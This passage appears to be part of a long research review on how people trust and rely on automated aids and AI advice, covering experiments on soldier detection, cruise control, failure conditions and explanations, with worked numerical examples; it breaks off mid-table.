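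People also underused AI advice in an experiment with performance-based pay, although the advice improved their performance. In *Knowing When to Pass*, participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with advice from an AI of high or low reliability. With the more reliable AI, they followed more of its recommendations *not* to bet, but no more of its recommendations to bet. Answers to a single question about trust in the AI could hardly have predicted both responses.

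### Does erring with the aid mean trusting it too much?

Dzindolet and colleagues' other soldier study, where the aid's verdict came first, seems to have found the opposite. Students made errors 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and the researchers took this gap as a sign of automation bias.

But a sensible user would also err more often when the aid errs. Suppose a student is certain, and right, on 60% of the photographs. On another 20% the student has a hunch that is right three times out of four, and on the last 20% can only guess. The best policy is to follow the aid whenever it is more likely to be right than the student. If the aid is 60% accurate, the student should follow it only on the photographs where they would otherwise guess. If it is 90% accurate, they should also follow it where they have a hunch. If the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the student's,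 the error rates are as follows.

| Aid's accuracy | Student's errors when the aid is wrong | Student's errors when the aid is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 40% | 0% |

This student uses both aids as well as possible, yet has a larger gap between the two error rates than Dzindolet and colleagues' students did. The gap alone is therefore not evidence of over-reliance. Even students who ignored the aid could show a gap, if the photographs the aid got wrong also tended to be harder for people.

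The gap was the same whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. A sensible user's gap should grow as the aid gets more accurate, because the aid is then worth following in more cases. In the example, the gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points. The real students seem to have followed a 90% accurate aid no more readily than a 60% accurate one.

This reduced accuracy mainly for students with the best aid. If the average error rates applied to each group, students with the 60% aid made errors on about 19% of the photographs, far fewer than the 40% they would have got wrong by always following it. Students with the 90% aid made errors on about 14%, but would have got only 10% wrong by always following it. About four fifths of their errors were on photographs that the aid had classified correctly. Students with a good aid therefore used it too little, much like those in the coupon experiments.

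## Experiments that told people why the system might err

Students in the soldier experiments often relied too little on a good aid, possibly because its mistakes made no sense to them. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) examined this possibility in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, with three studies at Cameron University. Students again did the soldier task and could choose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn the reward. A *superior* aid made fewer errors than the student, and an *inferior* one made more.

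### Trust before and after the errors

Students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable before they had seen it fail. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. In the second study, accurate information about the aid's record led students to rely appropriately on a superior aid only if they could not see its errors and received continuous feedback that it was doing better than they were.

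A running score can provide such feedback. It might show a student that after 100 photographs the aid has made 12 errors and the student 25, without revealing which ones the aid got wrong. A student who does see the aid's errors will find many of them hard to excuse. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the student's, the student will have been right on about 9 of the 12 photographs the aid got wrong. The aid will also have been right on about 22 of the 25 the student got wrong, but those successes are less striking because the student could not make out the photographs. A student who judges by the striking cases could conclude that the aid is worse, even though it has made fewer than half as many errors. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that errors on cases people find easy are particularly damaging to trust.

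Hiding errors is a poor solution outside the laboratory. An operator who never sees an aid's mistakes can't learn which of its outputs to doubt, and will be slow to notice if the aid gets worse. Explaining the errors would be better if it worked equally well.

### What the explanation changed

In the third study, students who learned why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more than students who received no reason. But they relied on inferior aids as much as on superior ones. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that knowing why an aid might err increases trust and reliance even when the trust is unwarranted.

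Whether this helps depends on how good the aid is. If an explanation increases the share of people who follow the aid by Δ, whatever the aid's reliability, average accuracy changes by

Δ × (accuracy of the aid − accuracy of the user)

Suppose that students are right 80% of the time by themselves, a superior aid is right 90% of the time and an inferior one 60%, and the explanation increases the share of students who choose the aid from 20% to 50%. Average accuracy then rises from 82% to 85% with the superior aid and falls from 76% to 70% with the inferior one. These numbers are invented, but accuracy would also rise with the superior aid and fall with the inferior one under any other explanation that increased the use of both equally.

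The explanation thus moved trust and reliance in the same direction, while reliance did not follow reliability. It is less clear that the explanation caused reliance to stop depending on reliability. Students without an explanation distrusted even reliable aids, so their reliance may have depended little on reliability to begin with. They may have used both reliable and unreliable aids too little, and students with an explanation may have used both more.

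The counting model of reliability estimates can produce this pattern. In that model, a failure can weigh more or less than a success. The table gives the estimate a user would eventually reach for each aid, with three weights for a failure.

| Weight of a failure | Estimate for 60% aid | Estimate for 90% aid | Aids worth following for a user who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times a success | 33% | 75% | Neither |
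| Same as a success | 60% | 90% | The 90% aid |
| A quarter of a success | 86% | 97% | Both |

Someone who counts each failure three times rejects both the 90% aid and the 60% aid. If an explanation only corrected this exaggeration, the user would follow the 90% aid and still reject the 60% aid. The user would follow both only if the explanation worked as an excuse, making failures count for less than they should. The students' choices fit a change from the first row to the last better than a change to the middle row. Their estimates of each aid's reliability would test this more directly, because under the model an excuse should raise the estimate more for the worse aid.

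The result is a problem for the view that trust is simply a predicted probability, because on that view a general explanation of why the system might err should not change trust. A defender could reply that students who had seen errors did not have a good estimate of the system's reliability, and that the explanation changed how they interpreted what they had seen.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether transparency, meaning how much of an aid's reasoning users can see, makes trust less sensitive to reliability. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) discusses four that varied both transparency and reliability. Gegoff and colleagues (2024) found that low reliability reduced trust less when users had more information. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) found instead that more information widened the difference in trust between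 a 65% and a 95% reliable system. Hussein and colleagues (2020) and Wright and colleagues (2020) found no interaction between transparency and reliability. Only the result from Gegoff and colleagues resembles that of the third soldier study, though in their experiment the extra information made users more accurate.

A recent experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues may help explain why the results vary. They studied 200 people who received AI advice, some of which was false. Explanations were directly associated with adopting less of the false advice. But they also increased trust in the AI's competence, and people with more of this trust adopted more false advice. If the direct effect led people to reject 10 more false recommendations in every 100, and the added trust led them to accept 8 more, the two effects would nearly cancel and the explanation would seem to do almost nothing.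 An explanation that doesn't help users recognise a false answer would have only the harmful effect. The estimate of that harmful effect is less certain than that of the explanation's overall effect, because the researchers could assign people to explanations but not to levels of trust.

### Why a known cause might make errors less damaging

Suppose the soldier detector reports a soldier on a hillside where the student sees only rocks. Without an explanation, the student may take the mistake as a sign that the detector is unreliable in general. If the student knows that rocks can have the same contrasts as a person, the mistake looks like a limited weakness in a method that otherwise works, and the student has less reason to doubt the detector's result for a meadow.

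Psychologists call the causes that people assign to events *attributions*. Weiner's 1986 theory of attribution classifies causes by whether they are internal or external to the actor, temporary or permanent, and within or beyond the actor's control. People are more optimistic after a failure if they think its cause was temporary, and more forgiving if they think nobody could have controlled it. They also tend to excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others. A student who overlooks a soldier may blame the brief exposure, but when the detector overlooks one, the student may blame its poor design.

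By this theory, telling students that the detector can confuse rocks with soldiers should make them more forgiving of its errors, but shouldn't make them expect fewer. The detector has no control over what the hillside looks like, but it will confuse the two just as often tomorrow. Students who rely on it more because they have forgiven it are therefore making a mistake, unless they had previously underestimated it. That mistake would explain the increased reliance on inferior aids.

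The third study's result could have other explanations. Telling people why an aid errs warns them that it will err, which may make the errors less of a shock. It also describes how the aid works, and Oduor found that presenting a decision aid's algorithm increased trust even with no account of its errors. To isolate the effect of a reason, an experimenter would need one comparison group that receives only the warning and another that receives only a description of the method. A further group could receive a false reason. If this increased trust as much as a true reason, the increase would come from having any reason at all, and giving reasons would do little to protect people from a bad aid.

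### Unexplained errors in a pattern-learning task

Van Dongen and van Maanen ran an experiment on these attributions with de Koning before publishing *A framework for explaining reliance on decision aids* (2013). The experiment is a chapter of van Maanen's thesis, *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010). The researchers asked participants how they understood the aid and its failures, without giving any of them a reason for its errors.

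The 79 participants, all students, predicted whether the next number in a sequence would be 1, 2 or 3. The sequence repeated the pattern 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but the researchers had changed a random tenth of the numbers so that nobody could predict it perfectly. After 40 practice trials, each participant completed two blocks of 100 trials with advice from a computer aid. Forty made a prediction, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. The other 39 saw the advice first and answered once. Everyone learned the correct number after each trial.

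The aid was right about 70% of the time, and its errors came at random, with no visible cause. In a cover story, the researchers described it as pattern-learning software that a company wanted to test before using it on naval ships. They also told participants that people and the software were both imperfect and right about 70% of the time, depending on training, so that participants wouldn't expect a perfect machine.

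After each block, participants estimated the aid's reliability and their own. On a scale from −3 to 3, they also rated how well they understood the aid's decision process and their own, how responsible they felt for the outcome, and how much temporary, external and uncontrollable factors accounted for the aid's errors and their own. The difference between the two reliability estimates gives what the researchers call relative trust, which therefore compares perceived reliabilities rather than attitudes. The difference between the two understanding ratings gives relative understandability.

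Participants blamed temporary and uncontrollable causes less for the aid's errors than for their own. They also persistently underestimated the aid's reliability, despite being told the figure and getting feedback on every trial. Warning them that the aid was imperfect therefore did not prevent underestimation. This makes it less likely that the explanation in the third soldier study worked only as a warning, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and measures differed.

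Participants may not have been wrong about the causes of the aid's errors. Each error was random, and in that sense temporary and uncontrollable, but the aid's 30% error rate was lasting. A person could recognise that no particular error had a deeper cause and still expect just as many in the next block. Participants' clearer mistake was misjudging how often the aid was right.

Although participants underestimated the aid, on average they still trusted it more than themselves and perceived it as 30% more reliable. Yet when the aid disagreed with their first prediction, they followed it no more often than they kept their own answer. Under the relative-trust rule, they should have switched nearly every time.

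The overall rates of agreement overstate how much participants relied on the aid. Their final answers matched the aid's on 72.5% of trials when they predicted first and on 72.2% when the advice came first. But two predictors who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on about 54% of trials without influencing each other. Participants needed to adopt the aid's answer in only about four out of ten disagreements to raise this to 72.5%. Whose answer they chose may have made little difference to their accuracy, because if they were right 70% of the time by themselves, as the researchers intended, they were as accurate as the aid.

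Van Maanen reports that relative trust only partly predicted how often people relied on themselves. People also kept their own answer more often if they understood their own reasoning better than the aid's. The researchers had expected this from Yaniv and Kleinberger's (2000) theory that people underuse advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion and how strong those reasons are, but not the reasons behind the advice. A participant who has just noticed that 3 usually follows 2 has a reason to choose 3. If the aid recommends 1, the participant can weigh that reason only against the aid's record.

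In the attribution account, an explanation makes an error less damaging to trust, and users rely on the aid more because they trust it more. But in Yaniv and Kleinberger's account, understanding the advice can increase reliance even if the user's opinion of the aid's reliability stays the same. A general reason for error would do little to increase such a user's reliance, because knowing why an aid sometimes fails provides no argument for its present answer.

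Relying on a feeling of understanding did not necessarily improve people's choices. In a related experiment in the thesis, participants' choices between their own prediction and the aid's were right 66% of the time over two sets of 101 trials. A program that had no access to anyone's reasons, and simply chose whichever of the two had been right more often, was right 70% of the time.

The ratings cannot show that poor understanding caused people to reject advice. Someone who dislikes computers might, for that reason, both call the aid hard to understand and reject its advice. The evidence on what predicts reliance also comes from a small group, because only the 40 participants who predicted first could show how they resolved disagreements with the aid.

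### Errors of the weather and errors of the forecaster

Short compared two causes of error more directly, in two experiments with 208 and 163 people. Participants decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if more than six inches of snow fell. An automated forecast was either 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data. In the first experiment, the forecast was sometimes wrong because the weather was hard to predict. In the second, the forecast's algorithm miscalculated, so the raw data could disagree with the forecast.

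Short suggests that people may forgive errors caused by an unpredictable environment more easily than mistakes in calculation, as attribution theory predicts. Participants reported high trust overall, but they trusted and relied on the 90% forecast more than the 70% one. They also tended to rely on the 90% forecast less than they should have. Most people know from experience why weather forecasts go wrong, so this is some evidence that people can understand a system's errors and still tell a good version of the system from a bad one.

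The experiments are a weaker test of forgiveness because Short varied the cause of error between experiments instead of randomly assigning people to a cause within one experiment. Any difference in trust could therefore also reflect differences between the two groups. Familiarity with forecasts may have mattered more than either cause.

### Does reliance follow trust only when errors are understandable?

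In the third soldier study, students who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more than students who were not. This result does not establish the broader claim that trust guides reliance only if people understand the system's errors. That claim concerns how trust and reliance are related within each group, and both averages could rise under several such relationships.

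Suppose there are 100 students in each group. In the group not told why the aid might err, 25 have high trust in it and 30 choose it. In the group told why, 75 have high trust and 50 choose it. Each row of the table shows one way this could happen.

| Role of trust | No reason: share choosing the aid among high-trust and low-trust students | Reason given: share choosing the aid among high-trust and low-trust students |
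|---|---|---|
| Trust never matters | 30%, 30% | 50%, 50% |
| Trust matters equally in both groups | 60%, 20% | 60%, 20% |
| Trust matters only with a reason | 30%, 30% | 60%, 20% |

Only the last row fits the claim, but all three produce the same averages. In the first row, giving the reason increases trust and reliance separately. In the second, reliance rises only because more students have high trust. A researcher who saw just the averages could not tell which row was right, even after pooling the two groups.

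The same distinction is clearer in a simple equation for how much a person relies on an aid:

reliance = a + b × trust + c × understanding + d × trust × understanding

If a score of zero means no understanding, *b* is the effect of trust on reliance for a person who understands nothing. The effect of understanding for a person with no trust is *c*, and *d* is how much each step of understanding strengthens the effect of trust. If reliance tracks trust only when errors are understandable, *d* must be positive and *b* must be close to zero.

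The increases in average trust and reliance in the third soldier study do not determine either value. Van Maanen's findings support the different claim that relative trust and relative understandability both help to predict reliance. They also count somewhat against the claim that trust predicts reliance only when people understand the aid, because relative trust helped to predict whether people kept their own answers even though the aid never revealed its data, its rules or the causes of its errors. A defender of that claim could object that some participants probably thought they understood the aid, and that trust may have mattered mainly for them. Comparing the effect of trust between participants who gave high and low ratings of understandability would test this objection.

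The weak correlations that Patton collected are consistent with a milder claim, that trust predicts reliance better when people understand why the automation fails. People in most experiments may not understand this, which might be why the correlations are weak. An experimenter could test this by giving a random half of participants a reason for the errors, then comparing the correlation between trust and reliance in the two halves. The experiment would need about 167 people in each half to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from one of zero, and more if each person chose only once between the aid's answers and their own.

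## Teaching people the conditions under which a system fails

The students in the third soldier study learned why their aid might make mistakes, but not which photographs it might get wrong. A general reason like this doesn't help people decide when to use an aid, because they need a failure condition they can recognise.

### What a failure condition is worth

Suppose an aid helps a coastguard officer identify distant ships. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather, which accounts for two thirds of cases, and 50% of the time in fog. Without the aid, the officer is right 70% of the time in any weather.

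| Policy | Clear weather | Fog | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follow the aid | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Follow the aid only in clear weather | 95% | 70% | 87% |

If the officer learns only that the aid sometimes confuses ships with similar hulls, and can't tell which ships it has confused, her best policy is still to follow it every time. She stays at 80%. If she learns about the fog, she can reach about 87%. For someone who would otherwise always follow the aid, the gain from knowing a failure condition is

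share of cases it covers × (user's accuracy in those cases − aid's accuracy in those cases)

which here is 1/3 × (70% − 50%), or about 7 percentage points.

The gain is negative if the aid at its worst is still better than the user, as it was for the student who saw badly at dusk. The officer therefore needs to know roughly how often the aid fails in fog and how well she does without it.

She also has to recognise fog. Ignoring the aid gains her 20 points in a foggy case and loses her 25 in a clear one, and there are twice as many clear cases. If she notices 75% of the foggy cases but mistakes 30% of the clear ones for fog, the gains and losses cancel out and she is back at 80%. A vague condition such as "poor visibility" could easily lead to that many mistakes.

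Unlike a single stated reliability, separate figures for clear weather and fog would also still be correct on a foggier coast, and so would the policy based on them. If half of all cases there were foggy, the same aid would be right only 72.5% of the time, and an officer who had been told "80%" would have the wrong figure.

### Drivers who knew the limits of cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the first description drivers receive of such a system affects them. A doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment and its behavioural results.

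The 51 participants formed three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system, one read an idealised description that left out its problems, and one read a description that included problems that never occurred. Everyone then used the same cruise control to drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

Participants worked on a visual task while driving. Drivers who expect the cruise control to have trouble should neglect this task and watch the road, so the researchers used their completion rate to measure their awareness of the situation. This rate is also a reasonable measure of reliance.

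| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to difficult situations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the side task when such situations arose |
| Problems left out | Fell steadily, without recovering | Drivers cut back only after they had met the problem once |
| Extra problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Awareness had declined by the second drive |

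The correctly informed drivers came to trust the system more and were careful in situations where it might fail. This is what Lee and See mean by specific trust. A single trust rating would have shown the increase in trust but not the caution. The result also agrees with Riley's finding about faults that people know of beforehand.

The dissertation concludes that failures do not reduce trust if drivers know about them in advance. The experiment supports this, but the drivers given the idealised description were misled as well as uninformed, so they may have lost trust because the description turned out to be false. Another group, told that the system sometimes fails but not where, would have helped separate these explanations. It would also have shown how much of the benefit came from knowing the failure conditions.

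Because every driver had the same cruise control, the experiment can't show whether well-informed drivers would have trusted a much worse system just as much, as soldiers given explanations did in the third soldier study. Knowing the failure conditions should protect drivers better than those explanations protected soldiers, since a worse system would fail outside the situations drivers had been told about, but the experiment didn't test this.

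### Limits that people forget

All three groups ended up with similar beliefs about the cruise control, close to those of the correctly informed group. Experience corrected beliefs based on the false descriptions, but it also made drivers forget problems they had read about and not encountered. Forgetting was harmless, and even useful, for the group warned of imaginary problems, but it would be dangerous if the problem were real and rare.

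The same forgetting occurred on real roads. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control (ACC). According to the dissertation, 15 drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and 3.5 hours of driving. They tended to forget limits they had not experienced. Every driver had read the manual, so the study can't show how much reading it helped.

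A few drives without trouble are poor evidence that a limit doesn't matter. If a problem occurs on one drive in a hundred, a driver has about a 90% chance of completing ten drives without seeing it. Advance information is most useful for rare problems like this, because drivers can learn about common ones from experience. The dissertation therefore recommends reminding drivers of the limits periodically, for example on the car's display.

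Understanding a system may matter more in an emergency than trusting it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues tested 26 people, including experienced users of cruise control, in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). Users' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. The finding about trust is weak because a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect. The finding about understanding is stronger, though drivers who understood the system well may also have been better drivers in other ways.

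### Where operators look and what they correct

An operator with several tasks can decide when to watch the automation if they know the conditions under which it fails. In flight simulations like the one Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used, 16 faults occur every ten minutes. Automation that is 87.5% reliable corrects 14 of them and leaves two for the operator, who has ten seconds to notice each one. Watching constantly for those two would leave little time for anything else. If the operator knew that both would occur in a recognisable two-minute phase, such as the descent, they could spend the other eight minutes on other tasks.

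In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) explained to operators how the automation's reliability depended on context. These operators detected significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments who had received no information about reliability. The improvement occurred when the automation was constantly and highly reliable, which is when people usually monitor badly. Bagheri and Jamieson attribute it to operators dividing their attention more efficiently because they better understood how the automation behaved.

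This result is more favourable than the one in Du and colleagues' review, but the original researchers' account of their own results deserves more weight. The improvement is still uncertain without a comparison group from the same experiment. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of knowing the context from the effect of receiving any reliability information at all. That would require a group that learned only the overall reliability.

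Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied what operators do with bad recommendations. They were interested in systematic failures, which recur for the same cause and so can be taught. (Van Maanen's pattern-learning aid, by contrast, erred at random, so there was no failure condition to learn.) Sixty teams, each made up of one person and two software agents, had to detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios.

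Knowing about the agents' reliability affected both the team's performance and how well operators corrected inappropriate recommendations, as did the proportion of tasks on which the agents were unreliable. Experienced operators accepted fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that even a minimal basis for understanding when to trust the agents helps operators decide when to use them.

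Fan and colleagues describe these as effects on trust, but they inferred trust from what operators did, so the experiment is evidence about reliance. Operators may also have corrected more bad recommendations only because they rejected more recommendations of all kinds. The effect on team performance makes this less likely, because indiscriminate rejection would normally have made performance worse.

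### Failures that are easy to learn

Two equally accurate aids can differ in how much people gain from learning when each aid fails. The table compares three aids that are each right 80% of the time, used by the officer who is right 70% of the time without help.

| Where the aid errs | Officer who always follows it | Officer who knows the condition and ignores the aid there |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often in any weather | 80% | No condition to learn: 80% |
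| 5% of clear cases and 50% of foggy ones, with fog in a third of cases | 80% | 87% |
| Never in clear weather and always in fog, with fog in a fifth of cases | 80% | 94% |

The officer gains more when the errors coincide more consistently with fog. She would do better even with a less accurate aid if its failures were easier to predict. An aid that was always wrong in the 22% of cases with fog and always right in the others would be 78% accurate, but she could reach 93% accuracy with it.

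In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. In their experiment, participants judged whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI, and had to learn from feedback when the AI tended to be wrong. They did better when a simple rule described the AI's errors and when the AI erred consistently under that rule. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers consider the simplicity and consistency of a model's errors, as well as its accuracy, when they choose a model.

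Simplicity matters because people have to remember the rule and apply it quickly. "Wrong in fog" requires one check, while "wrong in fog at night, unless the ship is moving" requires three. The participants had to discover the rule for themselves, and people who can read it may manage a more complicated one.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the effect of telling people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. In their experiments, 225 participants identified fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. A coastguard officer who had been ignoring the aid would need both effects to get from 70% to 87%, because someone who learned only to distrust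 the aid in fog might go on ignoring it in clear weather.

Letting people examine an AI's weaknesses is no substitute for describing them clearly. An experiment in He's dissertation, published by He and colleagues in 2024, tested whether debugging an AI system would lead people to assess its advice more critically. The 234 participants, who had to detect deceptive reviews, did not rely on the system more appropriately after the debugging exercise. They relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on.

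The coastguard officer would do worse if she lost confidence in the aid generally than if she knew nothing about its failures. If an exercise led her to reject the aid's answer in half of all cases, regardless of the weather, her accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%. Showing people examples of errors helps only if they can see what the errors have in common and recognise the same circumstances later.

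### An AI that screens skin lesions

In a larger experiment, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay users are better at judging an AI if they learn about its limitations before using it. The 418 participants, recruited in the UK and stratified by age, sex and region, each evaluated an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions, some of them melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer.

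For every lesion, participants saw a photograph and a melanoma score from 0 to 100. A reliability score indicated how closely the case resembled those the AI had been trained on, and a coloured map marked the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction. All participants learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand. The rest of the introduction depended on which of five groups they were in:

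- One group saw no example predictions.
- One saw two examples in which the AI was confident.
- One saw two examples in which it was unconfident.
- One saw an example of each.
- The limitations group also saw an example of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction although the lesion was the same.

After each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The trust and trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.93, so the researchers combined them. Participants also completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the AI before and after the 15 cases. The tenth of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy received a bonus, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully without encouraging high or low trust.

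The introductions had no reliable effect on the questionnaire scores once the researchers adjusted for people's general willingness to trust AI and a few other characteristics. They did affect the ratings of individual cases. Average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, before that adjustment, was as follows.

| Introduction | Average trust in predictions |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident examples | 70 |
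| Two unconfident examples | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus limitations | 73 |

Only the difference between the limitations group and the group without examples was statistically significant. The limitations group also gave higher estimates of accuracy than both the group without examples and the people who had seen two confident examples.

Surprisingly, people who had learned that small changes to a photograph easily caused the AI to fail trusted it most, though learning its limitations may have had little to do with this. The best test of that effect is the comparison with people who saw the same kinds of examples without the limitations, and these groups differed by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance. The limitations group trusted the AI significantly more than people who had seen no examples, but that difference combines the effect of the examples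 with that of the limitations.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limitations affected the calibration of case ratings, which they measured as the distance between a rating and various benchmarks of the AI's performance. The limitations group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of six benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. But raising a group's ratings brings them closer to any benchmark above them and takes them further from any below. In every group, average trust did not differ significantly from the AI's accuracy on the cases participants saw, so it is hard to say that any introduction clearly improved calibration.

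The disclosed limitation was also closer to a general reason for error than to a failure condition. A mole has no correct way up, so a user looking at one photograph can't tell that it has been rotated. A user could reasonably doubt a prediction based on a badly blurred photograph, but participants weren't told how much blur reduces the AI's accuracy. The reliability score was more like a failure condition, because users could see it in every case. But all five groups received it, so the experiment doesn't test whether teaching people to recognise unreliable predictions helps them. It also didn't measure reliance, because participants only rated the predictions and never had to make a diagnosis or decide whether to see a doctor.

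### Did the cases matter more than the introduction?

Ventura and colleagues also conclude that what people experienced mattered more than what they had been told. They divided the cases into five sets of 15 and randomly assigned each participant to one. The set a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, but an average of 30.6% of the variation in how far those ratings were from the benchmarks. The researchers take this to mean that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

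The second percentage doesn't support that inference, because most of the benchmarks differ between the sets. Suppose each of the five sets has 15 cases, and the AI gets 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 of them right, respectively. Suppose also that ratings from people who see the same set have a standard deviation of 13 points, roughly the spread in the experiment. The next table shows how much variation the case sets would then explain if distance is the rating minus the AI's accuracy on the set.

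| How ratings respond to the AI's accuracy | Variation explained in ratings | Variation explained in distance from accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 34% |
| Half a point for each point of accuracy | 12% | 12% |
| One point for each point of accuracy | 34% | 0% |

The figure for distance would be 34% if people ignored the AI's accuracy completely, slightly more than Ventura and colleagues found, and 0% if they followed it perfectly. A large effect of the case set on distance is therefore a sign that people did not adjust their ratings much. The observed figures of 6.4% and 30.6% lie between the first two rows and closer to the first. The match is rough because the 30.6% is an average over several benchmarks and the accuracies in the example are invented.

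The differences between benchmarks support the same conclusion. The case sets explained more variation than average when the benchmark was recall (the share of melanomas that the AI found) or precision (the share of its melanoma verdicts that were right). These two measures depend on only some of the 15 cases, so a single error can change them a lot, and they probably varied more between sets than overall accuracy did.

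The ratings are better evidence of whether the cases mattered more than the introductions. For trust in individual predictions, the case sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added another 5.4%. For the trust questionnaire, before adjustment for participants' characteristics, the case sets explained only 0.2% and the introductions added 2.4%. The cases did affect people's ratings, but the claim that they mattered far more than the introductions depends mainly on the distance measure.

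Participants had little chance to learn from their cases, because the researchers did not tell them which predictions were correct, and people without medical training usually can't recognise a melanoma by sight. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they couldn't get reliable estimates from the statistical models needed to test this. The drivers with cruise control could see when it failed. If participants had likewise learned the diagnosis after each case, experience might well have improved their ratings.

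## Explanations given with each output or after an error

Besides disclosing a system's limits before use, a designer can add information to each output to help the user judge it, or explain the system's mistakes after they happen.

### Reasons, confidence figures and warnings

Suppose the soldier detector reports a soldier on a hillside. The display might add a *reason for the answer*, such as an outline around the patch of contrast that triggered it. It might instead show a *confidence figure*, such as "72%", or a *warning* that the answer may be wrong because the light was poor. A reason is evidence for the answer, but the detector can outline a rock as easily as a person. A confidence figure gives the chance of error but not its cause. A warning marks only some answers as doubtful.

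Any of these additions can help the user tell wrong verdicts from right ones only if it tends to differ between them. Let s be whatever the display adds. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the verdict is wrong, given s = odds before seeing s × P(s | wrong) / P(s | right)

If the last fraction is 1, s should not change the user's mind. A warning is *diagnostic* of errors only if it appears more often when the verdict is wrong, and a reason only if it looks odder or more alarming in those cases. The table shows how much various warnings help a user who is right 70% of the time alone and whose detector is right 80% of the time.

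| When the warning appears | Verdicts that are right, with warning | Verdicts that are right, without warning | User's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every verdict | 80% | No such verdicts | 80% |
| On 30% of wrong verdicts and 20% of right ones | 73% | 82% | 80% |
| On 60% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones | 40% | 90% | 86% |

A warning on every verdict is true but useless. The 30% and 20% warning gives some indication of which verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't help this user, because even a verdict with a warning is right more often than she is.

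If a detector is right 80% of the time and displays a confidence of 80% beside every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from that figure which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

### An AI's answer and the reasons for it

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They paid 27 master's students for each correct answer to picture puzzles, where the task was to infer a missing panel from the pattern of the others. Students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

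| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence in the answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers didn't report trust ratings for this experiment, and a student's confidence in the final answer is not the same as trust in the AI, so the results can't show whether trust and reliance changed together.

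The students ended up right on 49.8% of the 206 occasions when their first answer differed from the AI's. Always switching to the AI's answer would have made them right on only slightly more, because the reported percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of these occasions, or 52%. This is well below the 76% past accuracy that the students had read about. That figure was a rough average for two different models, one of which had solved 87.9% of a standard test set and the other 10 of 16 puzzles. The researchers had also favoured difficult puzzles for the study.

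Following the AI when it was wrong reduced the students' accuracy more than following it too rarely. After seeing its answer, they were right on 65% of these occasions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. After they saw the explanation, the figures were 62% and 34%. The explanations evidently did not help them spot the AI's errors, though a sample of 27 may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

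Cohen and colleagues then showed separate groups of 20 students different additions to the AI's answers. One experiment used similar puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six of ten questions. The table leaves out the puzzle groups that saw a heatmap, only the AI's answer, or no AI.

| Task and addition | Trust, 1 to 5 | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
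|---|---|---|---|---|
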